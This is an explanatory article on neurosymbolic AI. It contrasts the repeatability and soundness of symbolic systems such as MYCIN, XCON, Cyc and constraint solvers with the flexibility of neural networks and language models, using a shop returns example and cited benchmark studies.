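# Neural flexibility and symbolic determinism in neurosymbolic systems, and what code-trained language models changed

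## What is traded between neural and symbolic systems?

Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence is the area of AI research that builds systems that divide work between a neural network and a symbolic system. A symbolic system is a program that applies explicit, human-readable rules to discrete symbols. Examples include payroll software and programs that plan train timetables from a list of constraints. People write the rules, and anyone who can read the notation can check them. A neural network's behavior comes from numerical weights, often billions of them, which a training procedure has adjusted to fit a large set of examples, so it has no written rules that a person could find and read.

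A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. *Neurosymbolic AI* (Szeider, 2026), a tutorial on joining language models to exact solvers, describes their use as text completion, in which the user supplies a question and the model continues the text with an answer. Further training turns the predictor into an assistant. All leading models have also been trained on large amounts of program code, so they can write in formal languages as well as in English.

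An engine is an exact program that runs or checks formal text, such as an interpreter for a programming language, a database, a proof checker, or a solver, which searches for values that satisfy a set of constraints. Szeider notes that solvers for propositional logic routinely handle formulas with millions of variables. But an engine can work on a problem only after someone has translated it from ordinary language into the engine's language. Both this translation and its result are called formalization, and a formalization is faithful if it means what the original text means. Szeider treats formalization as the first barrier to using solvers. For example, hardly anyone can write constraints that capture what "fair" means for a timetable, although most people can describe a fair one.

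Definitions of a neurosymbolic system vary in strictness. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) counts any method that combines neural and symbolic techniques to learn from data and reason logically. *Defining neurosymbolic AI* (2025) more exactly defines a neurosymbolic model as a logical language with its semantics, plus a belief function, which is a neural network that puts a weight on each possible state of affairs. Inference adds up the weights of the states that the logic selects. Suppose a shop must take back an old kettle only if it is faulty, and a network given the customer's note puts 0.95 on "faulty" and 0.05 on "not faulty". The shop's rule gives "faulty" the value 1 and "not faulty" the value 0, so the return is due with probability 1 × 0.95 + 0 × 0.05 = 0.95. This definition fits systems whose networks output probabilities. Common usage is broader and includes a language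 model that writes a short program for an interpreter to run.

The standard reason for combining neural and symbolic systems is that each has strengths the other lacks. As *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the trade-off, neural methods are flexible across diverse inputs but struggle with consistency and verifiability, while symbolic systems give formal guarantees but need structured input. Symbolic systems are also brittle, meaning that they fail abruptly on inputs slightly outside those their designers planned for. People often shorten this trade-off to determinism versus flexibility, but both terms are too broad, and a small example is enough to separate their meanings.

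### A returns policy and five orders

A shop's policy reads: "Items may be returned within 30 days of delivery, except gift cards. Faulty items may be returned at any time." Today is 1 June, and five customers want their money back.

| Order | Item | Delivered | Days since delivery | Customer's note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Laptop | 10 May | 22 | none |
| B | Gift card | 20 May | 12 | none |
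| C | Kettle | 2 March | 91 | "stopped heating after a week" |
| D | Lamp | 2 May | 30 | none |
| E | Gift card | 25 May | 7 | "code doesn't work" |

A programmer whose database holds the item type and the delivery date would probably write something like "accept the return if the item is not a gift card and at most 30 days have passed since delivery, otherwise refuse". The rule accepts A and refuses B with very little computation, and gives the same results every time. It also wrongly refuses C, whose note describes a fault, because the policy sets no time limit on faulty goods. The programmer can add a search for "faulty" or "broken", but C's note contains neither word. Searching for "stopped" would match C's note, but also one from a customer who has stopped needing a kettle. A tick box marked "faulty" works better, but only because the customer or a clerk then decides whether the item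 is faulty.

A language model handles C easily. It can connect "stopped heating" with a fault even though nobody listed the phrase, and it would very likely do the same if the note were misspelled or written in Portuguese.

Arithmetic alone can't settle order D, because the policy doesn't say how to count the days. Wicke (2012), in *Computation of Time Limits*, notes that the method is not self-evident and traces the common European rule, that the day of the triggering event does not count, to Roman law. Without this rule, someone whose parcel arrived at four in the afternoon would unfairly lose most of a day. The Council of the European Communities' *Regulation (EEC, Euratom) No 1182/71* (1971) has the same rule and lets the period run to the end of its last day. Counted this way, 3 May is day 1 and 1 June is day 30, so the lamp can still be returned today. The regulation governs acts of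 the Council and Commission, not shops, and other wordings give other results. Zhyrko, Verberne and Han (2026), in *Time as Structure*, a study of filing deadlines in British employment law, describe periods "beginning with" an event, where the day of the event does count. Had the shop written "30 days beginning with the day of delivery", D would have expired on 31 May.

The programmer has to settle this, knowingly or not, by typing "at most 30" or "less than 30". A language model has to settle it too, and then count the days. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) tested seven small models on calendar arithmetic without tools, and the best of them, GPT-5-nano, gave the exact answer on 73% to 78% of items. This is poor evidence that a strong current model would miscount D, because the test included no leading model and its items involve clock changes, the international date line and week numbering, which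 are all harder than counting thirty days.

Zhyrko and colleagues gave language models redacted tribunal judgments with the governing statute and asked for the deadline, a verdict on whether the claim was in time, and the working. The strongest model, GPT-5.4, applied the counting convention correctly in all seven of its responses, but in two of them its verdict contradicted its working and wrongly called a late claim timely. The output format put the verdict before the arithmetic, so the model may have settled on a verdict before doing the calculation.

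Order E falls under two conflicting rules, one that gift cards are not returnable and one that faulty items always are, and the policy gives neither priority. A program will return the same answer every time, but that answer may depend on the order in which the programmer wrote two conditions. A language model can point out the conflict, or it can apply one of the rules without mentioning the conflict, and its choice of rule can vary from run to run. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) studied such cases using ambiguities in Amazon's real return policy, such as what "unused" means for a particular item. Four models each handled 400 simulated return requests, with seven possible outcomes ranging from a full refund to escalation. All four reached the same outcome in only 4.2% of the requests. Each model also handled a subsample three times, and agreement between pairs of runs ranged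 from 28.6% (GPT-OSS-120B) to 69.5% (GPT-4.1).

Those figures overstate how erratic the models are. Borkakoty and colleagues chose only ambiguous cases, and they let both the model and the simulated customer vary their wording, so the conversations differed between runs. Human annotators disagreed about as strongly as the models did. Much of the spread therefore comes from the policy. Even so, a shop that must treat two customers with the same complaint alike cannot do so by asking the model afresh each time.

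### Six properties behind two words

"Determinism", as people use it in this debate, bundles three properties, and "flexibility" bundles another three.

- Repeatability: the same input gives the same output every time. This alone is what "deterministic" strictly means.
- Soundness: the system never accepts or derives anything that does not follow from the given rules.
- Openness to inspection: a person can trace an output back to the facts and rules that produced it.
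- Coverage of unforeseen inputs: the system gives an answer, instead of failing or abstaining, on inputs that nobody planned for.
- Tolerance of noise: misspellings, rewordings and missing fields do not change the answer when the meaning stays the same.
- Transfer to new domains: moving the system from returns to, say, parking fines takes little new work.

Coverage is how many orders a system answers, whether or not the answers are right. The hand-written rule covers all five orders but gets C wrong. A more careful version, which sends an order to a clerk if it has a note, covers three of the five and gets all three right.

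Repeatability is the property people most often confuse with being right. The "less than 30" version of the shop's rule wrongly refuses every customer who arrives on the thirtieth day. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that separates the two properties. If a system succeeds at a task in a fraction *p* of repeated runs, its outcome consistency is (2*p* − 1)². Five successes in five runs score 1, as do five failures, while four successes in five score 0.36.

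A random process can also be dependable. The Miller–Rabin test, a standard way to check whether a large number is prime, uses randomly drawn numbers to look for evidence that the candidate is composite. A composite number passes a single round with probability at most 1/4. The chance that it passes 20 independent rounds is below one in a trillion, even though each run of the test can draw different numbers.

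More capable language models are not always more repeatable. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on every task in two benchmarks. Where they could, they set the temperature to zero to remove chance from the choice of each token. Outcomes still varied because rounding in parallel arithmetic depends on factors such as server load. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can approach a task in more ways.

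Two deterministic programs can still disagree, for example about whether an application arrived on time. Monat, Fromherz and Merigoux (2024), in *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law*, point out that software libraries treat the corner cases of date arithmetic differently, such as which date falls one month after 31 January. An automatic search for such ambiguities found several in a program for French housing benefits.

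Soundness holds only relative to the rules as written. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, stress that a guarantee covers the user's actual requirement only if the formal specification captures that requirement and the symbols carry their intended meaning. In their example, a driving system must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. Because both require the same action, a network can learn to label pedestrians as red lights and every decision will still satisfy the rules. The fault appears when someone reuses the network in an ambulance, which may cross red lights but must still stop for people.

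Inspecting the intermediate labels would reveal that error but not explain it. A trace for order C might read "item faulty, therefore accept". This describes the symbolic step correctly but, as Marra and colleagues observe of such traces in general, does not show how the network arrived at "faulty". The trace is still useful because the clerk can use it to see which step to dispute.

A system can also have some of the properties grouped under "flexibility" without the others. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) holds that current language models handle a great variety of topics without extreme sensitivity to wording. Rabanser and colleagues found that paraphrasing an instruction still changed the success rate of many models, by amounts that varied widely between them. These findings are compatible because a model can accept nearly any phrasing of a request (coverage)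 and still handle some phrasings differently (a lapse in tolerance of noise). Neural networks also don't always transfer what they learn to new kinds of input. In *When 1+1 ≠ 2*, small models with extra training on machine-generated calendar questions scored 75% to 87% on new questions of that kind, but 37% to 45% on calendar questions in more natural language.

Zhyrko and colleagues measured several of these properties at once, in a task close to the shop's. They compared a language model answering deadline questions directly with a pipeline in which the same model extracts the dates and a deterministic program does the counting. They made 427 test items by moving the key date in real judgments to either side of the deadline. The pipeline answered 286 items and got 90.2% right, against 61.2% for direct answering on the same items. It abstained on the rest, usually because it failed to identify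 the event that started the period. Over all 427 items, with abstentions counted as errors, the pipeline scored 60.4% and direct answering 64.6%.

The model was small and ran locally, and the 427 items derive from only seven cases, so the percentages are weak evidence about leading systems. The same deterministic program also computed the correct answers for the test, so a misread statute would have gone unnoticed. Direct answering was right on 101 of the 141 items that the pipeline declined (71.6%), a higher rate than on the items the pipeline answered. The pipeline declined questions because it could not match their wording to its rule, not because they were hard. Passing them to the direct model would have given 359 correct answers out of 427 (84%), but a third of all the answers would have had no computed working behind them.

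## Why are symbolic systems exact but brittle?

Researchers at Stanford built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics. It was an expert system, a program that applies rules its builders gathered from specialists. Its vocabulary was closed. Shortliffe (1976), in *Details of the Consultation System*, counts 65 kinds of fact that MYCIN could hold about a case, such as the site of a culture or the identity of an organism, each restricted to specified values. Fever was a yes-or-no question, and the type of infection had to come from a list that included meningitis and peritonitis. About 200 rules connected these facts, and by 1978 there were almost 500.

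Each rule had conditions and a conclusion, and the engine applied a rule only if it could establish the conditions. Suppose a laboratory has found Bacteroides bacteria in a patient with meningitis. Two of MYCIN's actual rules then apply in turn.

1. RULE060 has one condition, that the organism is bacteroides. It puts forward five drugs, each with a weight: clindamycin (0.99), chloramphenicol (0.99), erythromycin (0.57), tetracycline (0.28) and carbenicillin (0.27).
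2. RULE145 has two conditions, that the patient has meningitis and that the drug under consideration is cephalothin, clindamycin, erythromycin, lincomycin or vancomycin. Both conditions hold for clindamycin and erythromycin, so the rule excludes them.

Chloramphenicol, tetracycline and carbenicillin remain, and further steps choose among them. A doctor who expected clindamycin can see that RULE145 removed it, check the rule's two conditions against the patient, and dispute either the facts or the rule. The engine only compares symbols at each step, so the same facts always lead to the same drugs.

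A symbolic system can follow its rules exactly and still reach uncertain conclusions. MYCIN's rules could carry a number between −1 and +1 for the strength of an inference. One rule uses an organism's stain, shape and growth in oxygen to conclude, with strength 0.8, that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of gut bacteria. The engine treats the 0.8 the same way every time, but the number is a human judgment. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, point out that flawless logic can still lead to an error if the chain is long and each step is only usually true. If ten independent steps are each true 95% of the time, all ten are true only about 60% of the time.

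MYCIN did well on the kind of case its builders had in mind. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979), Yu, Fagan and colleagues ran MYCIN on written summaries of ten difficult meningitis cases and gave the same summaries to five Stanford faculty specialists, a postdoctoral fellow, a resident and a medical student. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all the prescriptions, along with the treatment each patient had actually received, without knowing that one prescriber was a computer. They found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, against an average of 55.5% for the faculty and 30% for the student. The best faculty member scored 62.5%, only two ratings out of 80 behind MYCIN, so it is safer to conclude that MYCIN performed about as well as the specialists on these ten cases, which someone had already summarized in writing.

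### Gaps in the vocabulary

Five years later, the computer scientist John McCarthy used MYCIN to argue in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984) that many programs of this kind would need common sense. He called expert systems "brittle" because they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers intended and usually do not recognize their own limitations. The first fault, a failure of coverage, is easy to notice. MYCIN was finished before doctors understood Legionnaires' disease, and when a user entered a bacterium missing from its lists, the program returned "unrecognized response", so the doctor at least knew to look elsewhere.

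McCarthy gives a more worrying example of the second fault, from medicine. If a user entered cholera bacteria in the patient's intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of fluid loss long before then. The input was within MYCIN's vocabulary, and the engine followed its rules. But MYCIN had terms for things such as bacteria, symptoms, tests and drugs, and none for illness or death, so no rule in those terms could cover a patient dying before the treatment worked. The program also did not predict what a treatment would do.

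McCarthy judged that MYCIN did reasonably well if its users had common sense and understood its limits. A doctor, for example, would presumably know to treat the diarrhea. The specialists he consulted disagreed about whether that was enough. Some would have let doctors buy MYCIN if somebody kept it up to date, while others thought it fit only for experiments because it did not indicate where its competence ended. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) describes this as a general trait of systems like MYCIN, which focus on a single task and often do not specify the limits of their knowledge.

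### Unstated knowledge and exceptions

A rule usually depends on assumptions its author never writes down. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) gives the example of a rule for medical interviews: if a doctor asks a patient "Do you have x?" and the patient says yes, conclude that the patient has x. The rule can fail when x is something people lie about, such as insanity in the family. It can also fail if the patient misunderstands the question or the doctor misunderstands the reply. Each wrong diagnosis adds another exception to the rule, and the list of things people lie about has to change as attitudes do.

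Human readers supply most of these conditions without noticing because they know what doctors, patients and interviews are, but the engine has no such knowledge. Lenat and colleagues illustrate this by replacing the rule's terms with arbitrary codes, so it reads: if the result of F083(A, B, C) was D, conclude F002(B, C). The engine would process this version exactly as it did the original.

An exception can also have its own exceptions, and the shop's faulty gift card may be one. Classical logic handles this poorly because it is monotonic, which means that adding a fact never removes a conclusion. In everyday reasoning, a new fact can remove a conclusion. In McCarthy's example, you learn that he has a car and conclude that you could ask him for a ride. You drop that conclusion when you hear that the car is being repaired, and return to it when you hear that it will be ready in half an hour.

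McCarthy had developed a formal method for such reversals called circumscription. Roughly, it assumes that a property applies to as few things as the stated facts allow. If the property is "being an exceptional bird", any bird can fly unless something marks it as exceptional. A programmer can then add penguins as an exception, and later an exception to that exception, without changing the rule about birds. So logic can represent exceptions, but someone still has to think of each one.

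### The labor of writing rules

Getting what specialists know into rules took more work than anything else, a problem researchers in the 1980s called the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. The best-documented case is XCON, originally called R1, which the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used to check orders for its VAX computers, add missing parts and plan where each component went. *The Formative Years* (McDermott, 1981) describes the first two years of the program, which McDermott built at Carnegie Mellon University. *R1 And Beyond* (Polit, 1984) continues the account from inside Digital, and *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) is the source of the last figure below.

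| Date | Rules | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Prototype for simple orders |
| September 1979 | 750 | Version ready for Digital's tests |
| June 1980 | 500 | Rewritten with less redundancy |
| December 1980 | 850 | In use at Digital's US assembly plants |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | Handles all VAX-11 systems made in the US |
| 1987 | 6,200 | About half the rules change every year |

The prototype took three person-months to build. McDermott guessed from its mistakes that it had half the knowledge it needed, but the rule base then tripled because special situations took twice as many rules as the basic task. In a trial on 50 recent orders in late 1979, experts found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and ten of them involved details that human staff did not work out at all. In daily use from May to December 1980, staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. The causes were split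 fairly evenly among five classes: wrong rules, missing rules, errors in the parts database, errors in the data entered, and misunderstandings by the person reporting. Only the first two were faults in the rule base, which suggests that such faults affected roughly 16% of orders.

Of the roughly 350 rules added to XCON in the second half of 1980, about 100 supplied knowledge that the reports had shown to be missing. The others gave it new abilities, such as arranging cabinets in a customer's room. Polit thought that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. Digital's staff needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could take over XCON's maintenance. At the 1987 rate, they were changing about a dozen rules every working day. Soloway and colleagues report that XCON still performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder to change.

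XCON is evidence that a large rule base is expensive to keep correct, but the expense seems to have been worthwhile for Digital. *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a university teaching page, reports that the program had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95% to 98% accuracy, and that it saved the company an estimated $25 million a year.

### Cyc and the attempt to write down common sense

Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to get around the bottleneck by writing down common sense once, for every later system to use. In the interview example, Cyc would hold general facts about communication, such as that it works only if the listener understands and the speaker wants to tell the truth. It would derive the "unless" conditions from these facts by itself, and Lenat and colleagues work through six of these conditions. They planned to carefully encode about 400 varied encyclopedia articles,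 together with the background knowledge each one assumed. A larger staff would then add the remaining 30,000 or so articles by copying and editing, which Lenat and colleagues estimated would take about 150 person-years.

Much of the knowledge Cyc needed appears in no encyclopedia. Lenat (1995) lists facts such as that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter while half a table is not a table. Lenat and Marcus report that by 2023 the team had spent about 2,000 person-years and written tens of millions of assertions by hand. The team would have had to write far more without good generalizations. For example, a single rule makes Cyc treat two biological groups, by default, as having no members in common unless one is a subgroup of the other. Stating this pair by pair for the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing would have taken on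 the order of a hundred million rules.

Liu (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, puts the project's cost at $200 million and judges that it failed. Lenat had predicted that Cyc would eventually know enough to learn by reading on its own. This never happened, and it seems clear that after four decades Cyc still needed people to write its knowledge for it. Liu is judging Cyc against the goal of general intelligence, which is much harder to achieve than usefulness. The CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic all sought its help, according to Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*. Cyc is proprietary, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of common sense it covers. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that being proprietary is also why Cyc had so little influence on AI research.

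### Two obstacles to using a solver

Modern solvers avoid part of this work, because nobody has to write rules for how to search. But someone still has to state the problem formally. A "fair" timetable might be one where nobody teaches more than two late classes a week, or one where any two teachers' totals of late classes differ by at most one. Both are easy to write as constraints, but they allow different timetables. Szeider adds that if an expert has to do the translating, every correction means another slow round of consultation.

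The other obstacle is speed, because a problem can be stated correctly but in a form that is impractically slow to solve. Suppose a golf club divides 32 players into eight groups of four each week and wants no two players to share a group twice. The groups are numbered arbitrarily, so the same week can be written in 8! = 40,320 ways, and the same two weeks in more than 1.6 billion. Unless the formal statement rules out these duplicates, a solver can explore the same dead end repeatedly under different numberings.

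The usual remedy is to add a constraint that narrows the search. For the golf problem, Szeider describes a constraint that fixes every player's group in the second week. Instances that had gone unsolved for ten hours then took three minutes. A language model proposed the constraint, a task traditionally done by an expert. Such constraints may exclude valid solutions, so Szeider runs the original problem alongside the narrowed one.

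Cyc also ran into the speed problem. Lenat and Marcus explain that its builders wanted a logical language as expressive as English, but general reasoning in such a language is extremely slow. Cyc's general theorem prover, which was meant to handle any question, timed out on more than a million queries in a row, and the team switched it off around 2013. Cyc now relies on over 1,100 specialized reasoners. One of them stores every chain of "is located in" facts in advance, so it can look up in a single step whether Austin is in the Milky Way.

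Once someone has overcome both obstacles, solvers are very powerful. A million yes-or-no variables allow 2^1,000,000 assignments, a number more than 300,000 digits long, yet solvers handle practical formulas of that size by ruling out enormous blocks of assignments at once. Some much smaller formulas remain out of reach, so size is a poor guide to difficulty. Solvers can also prove that a solution is optimal. In Szeider's demonstration, a solver found a 1,564 km tour of Austria's nine provincial capitals and proved that no tour is shorter for the distances given.

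### Symbolic systems that work every day

Compilers, databases and tax programs are symbolic, but few people would call them brittle. Each restricts its input. A compiler, which translates a programmer's code into machine instructions, accepts only text that fits a published grammar and reports an error if a bracket is missing. A date column in a database can't store "next week". A tax program takes numbers in labeled boxes. Lenat and Marcus, who set a long list of requirements for a trustworthy general AI, concede that calculators and calendar apps meet almost none of them but are still useful, because people understand what to trust them with.

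The rules for these programs are also easier to obtain than MYCIN's were. A language standard or a tax statute is already in writing, and a legislature that changes a rate publishes the new one, so nobody has to learn the rules by interviewing specialists and studying their mistakes. XCON falls between these programs and MYCIN. Its inputs were orders for parts from a catalog, which is a controlled vocabulary, but the catalog kept changing and much of the knowledge of how parts fit together was in people's heads. Brittleness therefore depends on where a system's inputs and rules come from, and the claim that symbolic systems are brittle is too broad.

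Controlled input makes more work for the user. A programmer has to learn the language. A taxpayer has to decide whether a spare bedroom counts as an office before ticking the box, and that may be the hardest part of the calculation. If the tick is wrong, the deduction will be wrong, and the program will usually have no way to detect the error.

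## Why are neural networks flexible but weak on structured data?

A taxpayer could describe the spare bedroom to a language model in any words. The model can handle varied wording because of how it represents text. It first turns every token into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers until tokens that people use in similar ways have similar lists, so "kettle" ends up closer to "toaster" than to "invoice". Later layers mix each token's numbers with those of the tokens around it, so the representation of "stopped heating after a week" ends up similar to that of "faulty", though they share no words. A misspelling usually changes the representation only a little.

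Similar representations tend to produce similar outputs because the calculations inside the network are mostly smooth, meaning that a small change in the input numbers makes a small change in the result. Smoothness is a disadvantage when a rule has a sharp boundary. Take the simplest possible network, a single unit that estimates the probability that a return is in time:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*k*(30.5 − *d*)))

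Here *d* is the number of days since delivery and *k* is a weight set by training. With *k* = 1, a laptop delivered 22 days ago gets 0.9998, but day 30 gets 0.62 and day 31 gets 0.38, although day 30 is clearly within the policy and day 31 is clearly outside it. Raising *k* to 10 changes those last two values to 0.993 and 0.007. Training is unlikely to raise *k* that high unless the examples include orders close to the deadline, whereas a programmer who types "at most 30" gets an exact boundary without any examples. Large networks can learn far sharper boundaries than this one, but where they do so still depends on which cases their training data covered.

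### A table as a string of tokens

A database stores the shop's orders as rows, and the engine can look up any cell by its row and column. If "days since delivery" for order C is 91, the engine fetches that value directly. A language model gets the table as one long string of tokens with the column names at the start, and it has to work out from the layout which name belongs to the 91. This is easy with five rows but harder with a thousand, when the column names may be tens of thousands of tokens back.

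The string also puts the rows and columns in a sequence, although the shop's orders mean the same in any arrangement. Language models keep track of each token's position because word order changes the meaning of a sentence. The five rows can be arranged in 120 ways and so can the five columns, so this one small table can be written as 14,400 different strings. Nothing in the design of a language model guarantees the same answer for all of them, so the network has to learn to ignore the arrangement.

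Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Inference Enhanced by External Knowledge*, add that converting a table to text can lose or distort information, and that large tables may not fit into a model's input. Pictures of tables are even harder for models to process. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking with Tables*, found that Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model that accepts images, did significantly worse with only a picture than with both the picture and the full table, and that more complex layouts lowered its accuracy further.

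### How errors accumulate

Sorting a list or adding up a column takes many steps. If a model gets each step wrong with probability *e*, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that it gets all *n* steps right is (1 − *e*)^*n*. With an error rate of 0.1% per step, the chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake is about 37%.

| Error rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
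|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

Cutting the error rate to a tenth allows about ten times as many steps for the same chance of success. The computer scientist Yann LeCun used the formula in a 2023 talk to argue that models which write one token at a time are doomed, because each token is another chance to leave the set of correct answers.

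The argument is weaker than it looks because real mistakes are not independent. They cluster on inputs that are hard for the model, which raises the chance of a flawless run. If half of all calculations carry no risk and the other half have an error rate of 0.2% per step, the average is still 0.1%, but a 1,000-step calculation succeeds 57% of the time. Other departures from independence lower the chance of a flawless run. For instance, the error rate may climb as the working gets longer and the model has more to keep track of.

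The formula also assumes that mistakes are never corrected. Current models usually write out their working before they answer, and they often correct it. If a model corrects 90% of its mistakes, the effective error rate falls from 0.1% to 0.01%, and 1,000 steps succeed 90% of the time. Voting can lower the error rate further. With three attempts at each step, the majority is wrong only if at least two attempts are, which happens about three times in a million. 1,000 steps then succeed 99.7% of the time.

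Both calculations assume that the check is independent of the mistake. A model that has misread a cell may well misread it again when it checks, and three attempts that share the misreading will agree on the wrong answer. The benefit of self-correction should therefore be measured for each kind of task.

### Predicting a missing column

People who say that neural networks are bad at structured data may mean either of two tasks. One is predicting a missing column, such as using past orders to estimate which new orders customers will return. The other is answering an exact question, such as how many kettles were returned in May. Much of the networks' poor reputation comes from prediction, where they lagged behind other methods for years.

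Boosted decision trees used to be the best tool for prediction on tabular data. A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about a row, such as whether the price is above €40. Boosting adds trees in sequence, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones. In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?*, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) compared tree-based models with neural networks on 45 datasets, mostly with around 10,000 rows, and the trees predicted better. This was partly because the networks favored smooth functions and had trouble with irregular patterns, which trees capture with sharp thresholds. Uninformative columns also hurt the networks more than the trees.

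In the same year, Hollmann and colleagues introduced TabPFN, a network trained on millions of artificial tables. A user gives it a table in which some rows have known answers and others don't, and it predicts the missing answers in one pass without further training. Its designers left out information about row positions, so shuffling the known rows does not change the prediction. The first version was meant for tables of up to about 1,000 rows.

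Networks of this kind, called tabular foundation models, have since overtaken the trees on TabArena, a public benchmark. *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes it as 51 datasets of up to 100,000 rows, chosen from 1,053 candidates to represent real tables. *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026) cites TabArena as evidence that two such models, TabPFN v2.5 and TabICLv2, are strong, but still recommends CatBoost, a boosted-tree program, as a baseline that works well without tuning. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that the strongest variant of the newest TabPFN beats AutoGluon 1.6, an automated system that combines many models, in 79% to 82% of TabArena comparisons, depending on AutoGluon's settings. AutoGluon already includes tabular foundation models, so it is harder to beat than trees alone.

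The advantage also appears outside TabArena. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), TabPFN-3 predicted loan defaults better than CatBoost on 13 of 14 datasets and the size of losses better on 6 of 7. *TopBench* (2026) reports that no single family of models wins on every real dataset, but the general claim that neural networks do worse than tree-based models on tabular data is out of date. These networks still only produce estimates, whereas a question such as how many kettles were returned to a shop in May needs an exact count.

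### Answering exact questions about a table

D'Souza, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *Publishing FAIR and Machine-actionable Reviews in Materials Science*, tested an exact query engine and language models on the same tables. They stored 18 tables from nine review articles on methods of adding or removing material one atomic layer at a time in a database. They wrote 33 questions as queries in SPARQL, a language for searching databases of linked facts. One query retrieves every process that etches away more than half an ångström per cycle, with its reactants and temperature.

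The language models received the questions in detailed English that named the table and columns to use. In one condition they had the article as a PDF, and in the other they had the database's table as a plain text file. The score combines how many cells in a model's answer match the engine's answer with how many of the engine's cells the model found. The table shows the three commercial models and the best of five open ones.

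| Model | Article as PDF | Table as text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.7% | 74.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.1% | 70.3% |
| ChatGPT 5.1 | 40.6% | 63.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.8% | 49.3% |

Every model did better with a clean table, so part of the difficulty was getting the data out of the PDF. Even then, the best model fell about a quarter short of a perfect score. The score gives partial credit for near misses, so this shortfall is not the share of cells that were wrong. For example, a temperature of 270 °C where the engine has 300 °C earns 90% for the value. The models did worst on questions that combined several numerical limits, grouped rows into categories or joined tables. On some of these, the average score over all models and conditions was below 20%.

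The engine scored 100% only because its answers were the reference. At least one of those answers looks wrong. Question 32 asks for the highest selectivity (how much faster a process etches one material than another) in each family of chemicals, and the engine returned 0 for the C₄F₈ family. Yet its answer to question 31, which draws partly on the same data, lists C₄F₈ processes with selectivities above 10. D'Souza and colleagues explain that the query could process few of the values as numbers, and the engine presumably treats an entry such as "> 10.0" as text. A model that answered question 32 correctly would have lost marks, but one question in 33 can't account for the gap.

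The engine's 100% also leaves out the work of the people who curated 18 tables and wrote 33 queries before it could answer anything. And an engine helps only if the query expresses the question. Lin and colleagues collected results for GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, which verified 62.3% of statements correctly by translating them into database queries and 71.5% by judging them directly from the table and a few examples. The commercial models in the materials study date from late 2025 and the open ones are older, so today's models would probably score higher on its questions, though how much higher is unknown.

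### Combining rules

Many tasks require a system to combine rules in new ways. *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2018) introduced a test of this called SCAN, in which a small grammar turns commands into actions. For example, "jump twice and walk left" becomes JUMP JUMP LTURN WALK. Small networks trained on a random 80% of the commands got 99.8% of the others right. But when "jump" appeared in training only by itself, while other verbs appeared in all kinds of combinations, the networks got at best about 1% of the new "jump" commands right. A symbolic grammar would have needed only one new entry for the word to handle them.

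SCAN is no longer an obstacle. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou et al., 2022) used 14 examples to show a code-trained version of GPT-3 how to break commands into parts. The model then solved 99.7% of the SCAN test that holds out the longest action sequences for testing.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, extended the argument to longer tasks by testing models on puzzles of adjustable size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks has 2^*n* − 1 moves, so 8 disks need 255 moves and 10 need 1,023. Models that reason at length before answering did better than ordinary models on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size both kinds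 failed completely. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt made little difference. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models also began to write less working, although they had room for more.

A constant error rate can produce much the same collapse. Each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi doubles the number of moves, so a model that gets 0.1% of its moves wrong, independently, will solve the puzzle 77% of the time with 8 disks, 36% with 10 and less than 2% with 12. But length cannot be the whole explanation. One model made up to about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but no more than five in River Crossing, a puzzle about ferrying people in a small boat, which probably appears less often in training data.

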